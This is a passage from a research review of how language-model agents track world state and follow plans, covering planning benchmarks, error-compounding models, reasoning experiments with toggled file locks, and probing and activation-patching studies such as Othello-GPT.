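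The agent solved 68 tasks, the offline version 65, and the classical planner Fast Downward 87. With one run per task, the difference between the agent and the offline version could easily be due to chance, and the agent used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved task as the offline version. However, the offline version had a generous set-up because it could keep guessing until time ran out, and it typically made 15 attempts on the tasks it failed.

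The agent could look up both the state and the applicable actions, so poor tracking can't explain most of its failures. Göbel and colleagues argue that the simulator shows that an action worked but not whether it brought the goal any closer. The agent gave up on six tasks because it judged them unsolvable, but the offline version found plans for four of them. The agents in the previous experiment almost never made this mistake. Time was probably a factor too. The agent's 186-action plan for one hard task took 108 to 136 seconds, and at that pace only about 250 to 310 actions fit into three minutes. Fast Downward's plans for the hardest tasks it solved averaged 375 actions, even after they were improved.

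Seeing the state made a much bigger difference in a cooking simulator. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Robotouille*, had GPT-4o assemble sandwiches and burgers. When it wrote a complete plan and estimated the state after each action, it succeeded in 14% of runs. With ReAct, which showed it the real state after each action, it succeeded in 47%. The three experiments compare as follows:

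| Experiment | Model | What the agent sees after an action | After an inapplicable action | Best offline → best online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues | GPT-4o | A confirmation | The episode ends | 78% → 40% |
| Göbel and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | The new state | The agent can try again | 64% → 67% |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | GPT-4o | The new state | The agent can try again | 14% → 47% |

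GPT-4o appears in both groups of results, so the model alone can't explain the pattern. The tasks also differ, and no experiment has varied only what the agent sees or only the penalty for mistakes. Still, the results are consistent with older models gaining from acting online when the observations included the state they would otherwise have had to track.

### Effects that arrive later

Seeing the current state helps less when some effects of an action are delayed. In the second half of Robotouille, a patty put on the stove starts cooking immediately but is cooked only some steps later, without any further action. A good agent slices the lettuce in the meantime, so it has to remember the cooking it started earlier.

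GPT-4o's success with ReAct fell from 47% on the tasks with immediate effects to 11% on those with delays. The tasks with delays also tend to be longer and use more equipment, such as fryers and sinks, so delay may not explain the whole drop. The most common cause of failure was violating the precondition that a station can hold only one item at a time. This accounted for 53% of failures on the tasks with delays and about 25% on the others, even though the state description showed the agent what was on each station.

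Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then explained the rules in more detail and reran three of the tasks with delays. Failures due to the one-item rule fell from eight to four. But failures from misreading the state rose from five to seven, because the agent assumed that any meat on a stove was done, even while it was still cooking. Overall success rose from 30% to 40%, which could easily be chance with 30 runs.

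The benchmark also stops an agent after 1.5 times the necessary number of steps, which leaves little room to recover from mistakes. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) doubled that limit and used a newer model, Qwen3-235B in a version without long reasoning. ReAct then succeeded on 31% of the tasks with delays, while complete plans written in advance never succeeded.

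### Gradual errors or a sudden collapse

Agents usually fail more often as tasks get longer or involve more objects. The standard explanation is that small errors compound. If errors are independent and the agent can't recover from them, an agent that gets each step right with probability $p$ completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. At 99% accuracy per step, its probability of completing 40 steps is $0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to argue that language models are structurally unsuited to long tasks.

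The same formula also supports a more optimistic conclusion. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the length $H_s$ at which the success rate falls to $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693 steps. An improvement that would barely change the agent's score on a test of single steps therefore lets it complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

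Real errors may not be independent or equally likely at every step. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes that the error rate rises with the number of steps $d$ already taken:

$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma \frac{d}{L_{\text{eff}}}$$

Here $\epsilon_0$ is the error rate at the start, $\gamma$ sets how fast it grows, and $L_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of steps over which the model can still make good use of what it wrote earlier. Adding up these errors over $n$ steps gives a success rate of roughly

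$$\exp\left(-\epsilon_0 n - \frac{\gamma n^2}{2L_{\text{eff}}}\right)$$

The squared term makes success fall faster as the task goes on, but the curve is still smooth, and the extra decline was modest over the 60 steps measured.

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, argue that agents fail abruptly. In their account, an agent copes until the state it has to track exceeds its capacity, and then a slightly harder task makes it fail almost every time.

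Their main test is a puzzle in which the agent moves objects between rooms and containers. They separately varied the state size (the number of rooms, containers and items to track) and the dependency (the number of preconditions linking each subgoal to the current state). They ran each combination 100 times, with up to 40 steps per run. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved every puzzle with a state size of 5 and none with a state size of 20 or more. In a finer scan at the lowest level of dependency, the boundary between success and failure was at a state size of about 14.

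This drop is much too steep to come from independent errors that are equally likely for each tracked item. A perfect score in 100 runs at size 5 implies a true success rate of at least about 97%. With four times as many items, independent errors would still give a success rate of at least $0.97^4$, or about 89%, but the agent's actual rate was zero. Something about the larger puzzles made errors more frequent or more damaging. That could be a limit on tracking, but the success rate would also fall sharply if larger puzzles needed more than the 40 steps allowed, or if the description of the state became too long for the model to write out reliably.

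The choice of puzzle also favours finding a steep drop in success. Song and Cai first ran a pilot on several environments and kept one for the main experiment because its success rate dropped by at least 20 percentage points between neighbouring levels of dependency. Its results therefore can't show that steep drops are typical. Performance also collapsed in the two other environments they reported, a maze with keys and switches and a network of software tools, but size and dependency affected it differently. In the maze, the two mattered jointly, and with the tools, dependency already reduced success at the smallest size.

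The boundaries also don't match the models' general ability. Llama 3 70B reached its limit at a state size of about 10, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 14, GPT-4o at 16 and GPT-4o-mini at 19. GPT-4o-mini is a smaller version of GPT-4o and more than a year older than Haiku 4.5, so the claim that stronger models collapse at larger state sizes doesn't hold even for these four.

### Whether the state fails before the action

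Song and Cai compared the agent's description of the world with the true state at every step. They count the description as failed once its agreement with the true state, averaged over a few steps, drops below half. In collapsed runs near the boundary, the description failed before the first invalid action in 71% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and environment. Both happened at the same step in another 22% to 26%, and the invalid action came first in at most 3%. When the description failed first, it typically did so two steps earlier. Song and Cai conclude that the agent is already working from a wrong picture of the world when it chooses a bad action.

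The description is a record kept outside the model. At each step, one call to the model uses the record to choose an action, and another updates the record with the new observation. When the record is wrong, the action will tend to be wrong too, so the order of failure follows largely from how the agent is built. An agent that reads its whole history might fail in a different order. The result also doesn't show whether the model's activations contained the true state even when the record was wrong.

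In this system, the weak part was the call that updated the record. An invalid action was almost never the first error, so the call that chose actions mostly respected preconditions while the record was still accurate.

The figures are also a little hard to reconcile. A typical lead of two steps means the record had already failed two steps before the invalid action in about half the runs, but average agreement at that point was between 63% and 73%. Both can be true only if the runs varied widely or some records recovered after failing.

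### Carrying out a plan that is already given

An agent can fail at a planning task because it chose a bad plan or because it lost track while carrying out a good one. Sinha and colleagues isolate the second kind of failure by giving the model both the plan and the knowledge it needs. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number to each common word in a set. The plan is a list of these words. In every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total, which is the only state it has to track.

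Without any reasoning before the answer, nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, contrary to the simple formula. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. With a fully correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the researchers inserted, the more new errors the models made, including the larger models. They call this self-conditioning, and explain that a model trained to continue text plausibly continues a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

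Something similar may happen to agents in simulators. Sinha and colleagues reviewed an existing collection of annotated failures and judged that 48% of the ALFWorld failures resembled self-conditioning, with agents repeating earlier mistakes. This is a rough estimate based on other people's annotations, but it is consistent with the loops that Yao and colleagues saw in ReAct.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows that a single error rate can obscure very different kinds of tracking. Qwen3-8B, a small model run without reasoning, processed 400 records in sequence. It had to number each record, add two integers, and say whether the record's code had appeared before. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps, but its errors in recognising repeated codes were about nine times as frequent in the second half as in the first. This was partly because some codes now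 repeated after 150 or 300 steps, and partly because the model began to report new codes as old ones.

The perfect numbering was fragile. When Serval secretly raised one of the model's own numbers by ten, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. It was evidently adding one to the last number it had written, which doesn't require knowing how many records there had been. Inserting irrelevant text before each record made the numbering fail in all 20 runs, and so did inserting a helpful list of the codes seen so far. The additions were hardly affected. A model that seems to track a fact perfectly may therefore depend on being able to copy it from the line above.

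Reasoning models behave differently. In the experiment with running totals, Qwen3 models with thinking switched on kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors did them no harm. Sinha and colleagues then measured how many additions a model could carry out in a single turn with at least 80% success:

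| Model (2025) | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| DeepSeek V3, answering directly | 6 at most |

If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would correspond to about 99.99% accuracy per step. That is impressive, but a running total is about the simplest state to track, because it is a single number, every step can always be carried out, and the model can add the numbers in any order. An agent in a kitchen has to keep dozens of facts up to date and know which of them each action depends on.

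Tests from 2026 gave mixed results. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had models compute MD5, a standard checksum, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier results. A single wrong bit makes the final answer wrong, and the paper presents its results as evidence that compounding errors don't make tasks of this length impossible. According to Serval, however, the models sometimes lost their place in the sequence, which they had to track without writing it down.

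Losing track of state is still a major cause of failure for much newer models in messier work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) gave them long data-analysis projects in which later requests build on earlier results. Another model sorted their wrong answers by cause, and people checked the sorting. Errors specific to long tasks, such as forgetting earlier information or restoring the wrong version of an analysis, made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and as much as 69% for other models. In the largest group of errors, the model worked correctly on that turn but started from an earlier result that was wrong.

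## Whether written plans and reasoning keep up with a changing world

An agent that writes down its plan or a description of the current state can consult that text later instead of working everything out again. The text then serves as a world model if the agent uses it and corrects it when the world changes. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test whether agents do both by altering the agent's notes, its plan or its environment.

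### Why writing adds computation

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so the number of computations it can do in sequence before producing the next token doesn't grow with the length of the history. Some state-tracking problems seem to need more. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the hardest of these problems, such as following a ball under cups that someone keeps swapping, for histories of every length. (The proof assumes that the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which is a standard conjecture.) Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine if the number of tokens it writes grows in proportion to the input. Roughly, it writes down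 the state after each update and reads it back to compute the next one. The gain is slight if the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested small transformers that had to track which of 60 states a system was in. Models that wrote down the result of every step were always right, even after 128 steps. Models that wrote nothing could track about 8 steps with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight. Models that wrote down only some of the intermediate results did no better than guessing.

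File locks make a simpler example. Suppose a background process flips the lock on a file and announces that it did so, but not the new value. If 1 means locked and 0 means unlocked, the lock after $k$ flips is

$$\ell_k = (\ell_0 + k) \bmod 2$$

A file that starts out locked is unlocked after three flips, because $(1+3) \bmod 2 = 0$, with locked as 1. The agent has to work out whether the number of flips is odd or even, which the latest announcement alone doesn't reveal. Tracking state is easier in standard planning domains, where an add effect makes a fact true whatever it was before, so the last action that affected a fact determines its value.

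An idealised transformer can track parity, and so handle toggles, over histories of any length in a single pass, without writing anything down. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks toggles as harder than overwriting a value but easier than swapping two values. In practice, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6 coped well with overwritten values, but they fell to chance on toggles and swaps when inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. In He and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 models without their chain of thought scored close to chance on sequences of only four steps, including on a counting task that needs no chain in theory. Writing can therefore help a model even on tasks where it isn't provably necessary.

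### Locks that change in the background

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built an agent task around such locks. A small file system holds three log files and a report. The agent has to archive every unlocked log, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. It issues one command per turn for up to eight turns. The first observation lists every lock. A background job then toggles the lock on a random file after the second, fourth and sixth commands. The agent can check a lock, but this uses a turn.

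A file must be unlocked before it can be moved, so trying to move a locked file violates a precondition. Mouseli and Moayedi count only attempts that would have succeeded if the file had been unlocked, which excludes badly written commands. All observations and commands stay in the prompt in every condition, so the agent always has the evidence it needs.

They separated two ways in which reasoning might help. Generating it gives the model extra computation just before it acts, while retaining it in the prompt gives the model notes to consult later. The table shows the percentage of attempts that violated a lock:

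| Condition | Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8 | 15.2 | 28.5 |
| Reasons each turn, keeps only commands | 1.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Reasons each turn, also keeps its short replies | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Reasons each turn, keeps everything | 1.4 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

In the eight-turn runs, nearly all the benefit came from generating the reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, generating it lowered the violation rate by 20.9 percentage points, and retaining it lowered the rate by a further 0.5 points, which could be chance. The agent's success at the whole task also rose from 44% to about 75%, so it reduced violations not only by being more cautious. Reasoning also reduced violations in every other Qwen3 model tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

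In the sixteen-turn runs, which had seven toggles instead of three, keeping all the earlier reasoning did reduce violations, from 4.6% to 1.7%. Keeping only the short replies made no difference. In the eight-turn runs, Qwen3-8B wrote less than half as much per turn when it could see its earlier reasoning.

Toggle parity explains surprisingly few of the errors. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 106 of its 112 violations on log files involved a file whose last stated value was "locked" and which nobody had toggled since. To avoid these violations, the model only had to look up that value and obey the rule. It checked locks nearly twice as often as the reasoning agents did, so a lack of checking doesn't explain its failures. Reasoning almost eliminated errors on files whose lock had never changed, and most of the remaining violations were on files that had been toggled at least once. Most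 of the benefit of reasoning in this task therefore came from applying a known fact when choosing an action, and a smaller part came from updating that fact.

### Notes that a later event makes wrong

Mouseli and Moayedi tested what happens when an agent's notes go out of date. They took saved histories in which the agent had correctly noted a file's state, for example that beta.log was unlocked, and made two copies of each. They ended one copy with an announcement that the background job had toggled that file's lock. They then had the model choose the next command with or without new reasoning.

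For each model, there were 75 histories in which the toggle locked the file and 75 in which it unlocked it. The table shows how often the agent moved the file, without the toggle and then with it. The notes were in the prompt in every case:

| Agent | Note says unlocked, toggle locks it | Note says locked, toggle unlocks it | Update sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no new reasoning | 36 → 31 | 3 → 9 | 0.07 |
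| Qwen3-8B, new reasoning | 52 → 21 | 0 → 19 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no new reasoning | 33 → 17 | 0 → 0 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, new reasoning | 40 → 1 | 0 → 8 | 0.31 |

Update sensitivity is the sum of the changes in the right direction divided by the number of histories. For Qwen3-8B without new reasoning, moves of the newly locked file fell by 5 and moves of the newly unlocked file rose by 6, so the sensitivity is $(5+6)/150 \approx 0.07$. A value of 1 would mean the toggle always changed the decision correctly. Even a perfect agent could score lower, because it might have good reasons to deal with another file first.

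Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B still moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases, but in only 10 when the experimenters removed the outdated notes. The notes therefore made it more likely to break the rule. When the same kind of note correctly said that a file was locked, it cut forbidden moves from 19 to 3.

New reasoning made both models respond much more to the toggle, but Qwen3-8B still moved the locked file in 21 cases, all involving a file that the background job had toggled at least once before. The model often wrote that the file had been toggled "again" and still concluded that it was unlocked. This is a true parity error, in which the model treats two events as one. When Mouseli and Moayedi labelled each announcement with its place in the sequence, such moves fell from 26 to 13 in a fresh run. The labels had no clear effect on the agent that didn't reason.

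### What the reasoning has to contain

Reasoning might help simply because it gives the model more tokens to compute with, or because it puts the model in a careful frame of mind. Mouseli and Moayedi tested these explanations by taking 400 saved prompts per model and varying the text just before the command. The figures are lock violations out of all attempts:

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
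|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning has tokens | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Correct table of locks and locations | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

The dots show that extra tokens alone don't produce the benefit. The reasoning from a different episode is fluent and about the right kind of task, so style and a reminder of the rules can't explain the benefit either.

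The state-table control gave the models a perfect description of the current state, but they still moved files that the table listed as locked. Knowing the state and checking a precondition against it are evidently separate steps, and these models often skipped the second when they couldn't reason. With the table, the models stopped checking and started moving files, sometimes the wrong ones. The number of permitted attempts roughly tripled, from 22 to 69 for Qwen3-8B and from 31 to 108 for Qwen3.5-9B.

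Alternatively, the model may settle on a command first and use its reasoning only to rationalise it. To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start, and then swapped the reasoning between them. When the file was locked, Qwen3-8B never moved it with its own reasoning. With the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, almost as often as when the file really was unlocked (45). The history in the prompt still showed that the file was locked, but this hardly affected the decision. This experiment is much better evidence that the action depends on the thought than the edits to ReAct's worked examples, because it changes the agent's own thought at the moment it acts.

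Swapping the reasoning also changed which file Qwen3-8B moved when a toggle had reversed the starting value. Without reasoning, the model tended to follow the outdated value, moving the locked file in 17 of 122 pairs and the unlocked one in 4. With its own reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked one in 37. With swapped reasoning, the counts were 39 and 4. The swap made little difference for Qwen3.5-9B, whose own reasoning cut forbidden moves from 98 to 7 of 303 but didn't increase correct ones.

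Which part of the reasoning matters is less clear. When Mouseli and Moayedi reversed only the explicit statements about the lock, the decision to move the file changed in just one pair. They suggest that the agent follows the conclusions and plan at the end of its reasoning. However, *Thought Branches* (2025) found that models often ignore text someone else inserts into their reasoning, while replacement sentences the model generates itself have much larger effects. The small effect of the edited statements is therefore weak evidence that such statements don't matter.

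All these results come from two small open models by one developer, on one toy task with four files. In the outdated-note test, Mouseli and Moayedi also inserted most of the announcements into saved histories. A frontier model might notice that a note is out of date without reasoning at length, and an agent whose early observations have dropped out of the prompt would depend far more on its notes.

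### Whether agents follow their own plans

A plan has to guide many actions, whereas a thought about a lock needs to be right for only one turn. The plan's influence may be weak from the start. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open models write plans, then gave each plan to a ReAct agent running on the model that wrote it. A program checked whether the agent's actions covered every step of the plan in order, allowing extra actions in between.

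In the household game ALFWorld, only 22–27% of runs passed, compared with 12–25% for software issues in SWE-bench Verified and 28–68% on two sets of web tasks. In ALFWorld, DeepSeek V4 Flash's pass rate fell from 37% for plans of four or five steps to 21% for plans of six or seven. Roughly this drop would be expected if the agent had the same 80% chance of following each step, since $0.8^{4.5} \approx 0.37$ and $0.8^{6.5} \approx 0.23$. The other two models' pass rates fell to 10% and 5%, so they did seem to follow each step less reliably in longer plans. The exact figures are uncertain, because two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed only weakly with each other and with the program.

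Departing from a plan can be a mistake or a sensible response to new information, and a check of this kind can't distinguish the two. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) handles this better in one respect, because its scoring instructions include a separate check for whether the agent followed its revised plan. But they also count an omitted step as a failure even if the omission did no harm.

Success rates help to show whether the plans mattered. In ALFWorld, giving the agent a plan raised DeepSeek's success only from 44% to 48%. Oota and colleagues also built programs that forced the agent to work through its plan. One never revised the plan, and another let the model revise the remaining steps after each observation. Revision helped all three models in ALFWorld, with DeepSeek solving 63% of tasks instead of 56%. On software issues, however, two of the three models did worse with revision,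 and Qwen3.6-35B fell from 30% to 24%. An opportunity to update a plan is evidently no guarantee of a better plan. (Their headline result of 92% in ALFWorld comes from a program that carries out several plans and keeps the best attempt, so it owes a lot to retries.)

Agents can also lose track of a plan that someone else wrote for them. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 runs of a programming agent instructed to find a bug, reproduce it, patch it and validate the patch. They removed, added or reordered steps in the plan, or repeated the plan to the agent every five steps. The reminders reduced departures from the plan and raised success, which suggests that some departures happen because the model attends less to the plan as the history grows. However, agents did worse with a poor plan than with none, and some models skipped steps depending on how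 hard the bug was.

### Changing the world behind the plan

A more direct test is to change something the agent relies on without telling it. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) did this with command-line agents in *When Successful Strategies Fail*. They took a successful run, identified an assumption behind it, such as that a certain folder is writable, and changed the environment to make it false. They left the goal unchanged and kept only tasks that were still solvable but on which the original solution failed.

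Seven models averaged 84% on the original versions of the easiest set of tasks and 53% on the altered ones. GPT-5.5 fell from 97% to 74.5%, and the older open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 79% to 29%. GPT-5.5's score may be inflated, because Singh and colleagues used it to create the tasks and discarded any that it never solved.

Some altered tasks may be harder, but telling the agents about the change recovered a substantial part of the lost performance. Many agents could therefore cope with the new conditions once they knew about them. Agents often came across evidence of the change while working. The more adaptable models used it to diagnose the problem and revise their approach, while the weaker ones repeated what had failed and gave up early.

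*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) similarly reports that agents consistently found complete solutions that experimenters had planted in their environments but rarely used them. This is weaker evidence than the altered tasks, because an agent might have legitimate reasons to leave a solution file alone.

In both experiments, the environment was different from the outset, so the agents had no outdated notes of their own. Changes during a conversation resemble the lock task more closely. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, rewrote tasks as dialogues in which the user withdraws or replaces earlier requests. Average scores fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the dialogues contained more outdated information, although the final task was the same. As with the notes about locks, old text kept influencing the agent after a later message overruled it.

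Newer benchmarks apply the same idea to longer work. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) makes changes between related tasks without telling the agent, so only some of what the agent has learned stays true. A good agent revises only the parts that the changes affect. *AdaPlanBench* (2026) reveals a constraint only when the agent's plan breaks it, so it tests whether an agent can revise a plan separately from whether it can notice a change.

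Agents can also go off course when the world hasn't changed. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tests planning with large collections of software tools. In most failures, the agent made useful progress, then went off course and never recovered. This pattern accounted for 72% of GPT-5.4's failures and 71% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. These figures don't show how often agents recover, because they exclude runs in which the agent recovered and succeeded.

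### When a plan gets updated

Agents can improve a plan when the set-up makes them revisit it. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), web agents rewrote their plans after exploring a site. The share of steps in their plain-English plans that matched those a person would write fell from 80% to 65%, but the agents completed significantly more of their subgoals. Presumably, the first plans described a typical website and the revised plans described the site the agents had seen.

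How soon a plan goes out of date depends partly on how it is written. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) calls a plan's loss of usefulness over time "plan drift" and lists three things that speed it up: a detailed plan, an inaccurate planner and a volatile environment. In the lock task, the plan "move beta.log next" can become wrong after a single toggle. The plan "check each log and archive it if it is unlocked" stays correct after any number of toggles, but the agent has to find out for itself which logs are unlocked.

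A written plan or note works as an updated model when the agent reconsiders it in light of what has happened since. Old text is still valuable then, as the sixteen-turn runs show, because the agent can build on it instead of starting from scratch. If the agent acts on the old text without reconsidering it, the text is only a record and can mislead the agent as soon as a relevant fact changes. Current agents don't reliably notice such changes, even when they have the evidence.

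## What a model's internal activations hold about the world

An agent whose written notes are out of date may still have the current state in its activations, or it may have no such record and rely on simpler cues. Even if the state is found in the activations, the network may not use it to choose actions.

### Reading a fact from a network and testing whether the network uses it

Suppose researchers want to know whether a network that plans in Blocksworld encodes "hand empty". They run it on thousands of partial plans and save its activations each time at one layer and one word, which gives them a list of numbers, $h$. A simulator supplies the correct answer for each plan. A linear probe turns $h$ into a probability that the fact is true:

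$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the probabilities match the correct answers, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The researchers then test the probe on new plans. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, so a high score suggests that the network has already computed the fact. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can find more complicated encodings, but it is more likely to compute the fact itself from information about the input that remains in the activations.

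A high probe score can still mislead. If a fact is false in 90% of cases, a probe that always answers "false" is 90% accurate. Even a network with random weights passes on some information about its input, so researchers use its probe scores as a baseline. The probe may also detect something that correlates with the fact instead of the fact itself. In Blocksworld, the hand is always empty after "put down", so a probe for "hand empty" might only be detecting the name of the last action. Even if a probe does detect the fact, its score doesn't show that the network uses it.

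Researchers test whether a model uses the information in its activations by changing them. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) describe the common method, activation patching, in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. It needs two inputs that call for different answers. In Blocksworld, these could be two descriptions of the same blocks, one with the hand empty, where the model's next action is "pick up B", and one with the hand holding block D, where it is "put down D". The experimenters save the activations from the empty-hand run, then repeat the other run, replacing the activations at one layer and position with the saved ones. If the model now picks up B, the replaced activations affected its choice.

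To measure the size of the effect, let $D$ be the log-probability of "pick up B" minus that of "put down D". The effect of the patch is

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{full hand}}}{D_{\text{empty hand}} - D_{\text{full hand}}}$$

If $D$ is 4 with the hand empty, −4 with the hand full and 2 after patching, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the hand-empty answer. Because a patch carries over everything encoded at that spot, it shows where the relevant information is more clearly than what it is.

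### Board games and beakers

A more targeted edit changes the activations just enough that a probe decodes a different fact from them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) made such edits in a small transformer called Othello-GPT. In the board game Othello, a move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc, which then changes colour, so a player must know the current board to tell which moves are legal. The researchers trained the network on 20 million random games, written as lists of moves, without giving it the rules or pictures of the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when one of the four possible opening moves was excluded from the training games.

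A nonlinear probe classified squares as empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for a network with random weights. The researchers then edited the activations so that the probe detected a different disc on one square. After the edit, the network's predicted moves contained an average of 0.12 errors relative to the altered board, compared with the 2.68 expected if the edit had no effect. The edits worked equally well on boards that can't arise in legal play, which the network could not have memorised.

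Linear probes had failed in this experiment, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Since the turn alternates, the same pattern of activations means "black" on one move and "white" on the next, and a weighted sum can't undo that switch. Linear probes worked when they were trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead. A failed probe can therefore mean that the experimenters labelled the state with different categories from the ones the network encodes.

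Language models trained on ordinary text had already shown something similar. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) studied BART and T5 after some further training on text adventures and on descriptions of people draining, pouring and mixing beakers of coloured liquid. For the adventures, a linear probe on T5 got every fact right for 97% of the objects, compared with 82% for always guessing the most common state. For the beakers, the probe scored 76%, compared with 63% for assuming that nothing had changed. It got the complete state right in only 54% of cases for the adventures and 14% for the beakers.

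These researchers also tested whether the models used the encoded state. They took two texts, one in which somebody empties the first beaker and one in which somebody empties the second, and replaced the first text's activations for the second beaker with those from the other text. This combined the two into a situation neither text described, in which both beakers are empty. T5 continued with an instruction that made sense for two empty beakers 75% of the time, compared with 38% and 29% for the unmixed versions. Draining an empty beaker violates a precondition, so this is evidence that the encoded state helped the model avoid such violations. However, the situations were very simple, and the test doesn't show whether the model's mistakes came from errors in the encoded state.

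### How networks keep the state up to date

In 2023, Kim and Schuster tested how well language models keep track of rearranged objects, but good answers on such a task don't reveal how a model produced them. A network might update a representation of the world after each action, as VAL does when it checks a plan. Li, Guo and Andreas found no sign of such updates in small language models that they trained to predict the order of three or five objects after up to 100 rearrangements.

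Some of the networks combined the actions instead. Swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 has the same effect as a single rearrangement, and a network can compute that rearrangement without knowing where the cups started. It can then combine the results in pairs:

$$a_1a_2a_3a_4 = (a_1a_2)(a_3a_4)$$

Each layer doubles the number of actions covered, so $l$ layers can handle $2^l$ actions, and seven are enough for 100. The probing and patching experiments both fit this account. From layer to layer, the share of final states that a probe could read grew roughly exponentially, and the stretch at the start of the sequence where patching had no effect got longer.

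Other networks first took a shortcut, working out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, the same calculation as for the toggled file locks. For three objects, this cuts the six possible orders to three, and the networks then found the right one by combining actions as before. This method was usually less robust. Which method a network learned depended on its architecture and earlier training, and sometimes only on the order of the training examples. With either method, accuracy was nearly perfect on sequences up to about the training length and fell steeply on longer ones.

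We can learn little about preconditions from this experiment, because a rearrangement can be applied in any state. Li and colleagues also leave open whether language models use the same methods on ordinary text, where simpler ones are often enough. In *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Li, Raman and colleagues (2025) patched GPT-2 XL, an old model, while it tracked three objects in three boxes. The parts that mattered most attended to the last instruction that moved the object and picked out the box it named. This works because each move overwrites the object's previous location. On a more abstract task, where the next state depended on both the current state and the action, information about the action didn't reach the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model was probably matching patterns.

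### Planners that encode which actions are applicable

Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, probed language models that had learned to write plans. They trained copies of Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters from 2024, on Blocksworld and a simplified version of Logistics. The training examples came from one of three sources:

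- **Random walks:** short sequences of randomly chosen applicable actions, with the last state serving as the goal.
- **Random walks without repeats:** the same, but never returning to a state already visited. These cover more of the possible states.
- **Planner:** efficient plans from a classical planner.

All three sets were the same size within each domain. After training, 97% to 100% of the models' plans for new problems of familiar size were executable.

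The researchers then stopped each plan at a random step, added every possible next action in turn, and trained a linear probe to predict from the activations whether each added action was applicable. More than 90% of the actions were inapplicable, so they scored the probes with F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the applicable actions and labels few others as applicable. From the middle layers upward, F1 was close to its maximum of 1 for all the training sources, although none of the examples had contained an inapplicable action.

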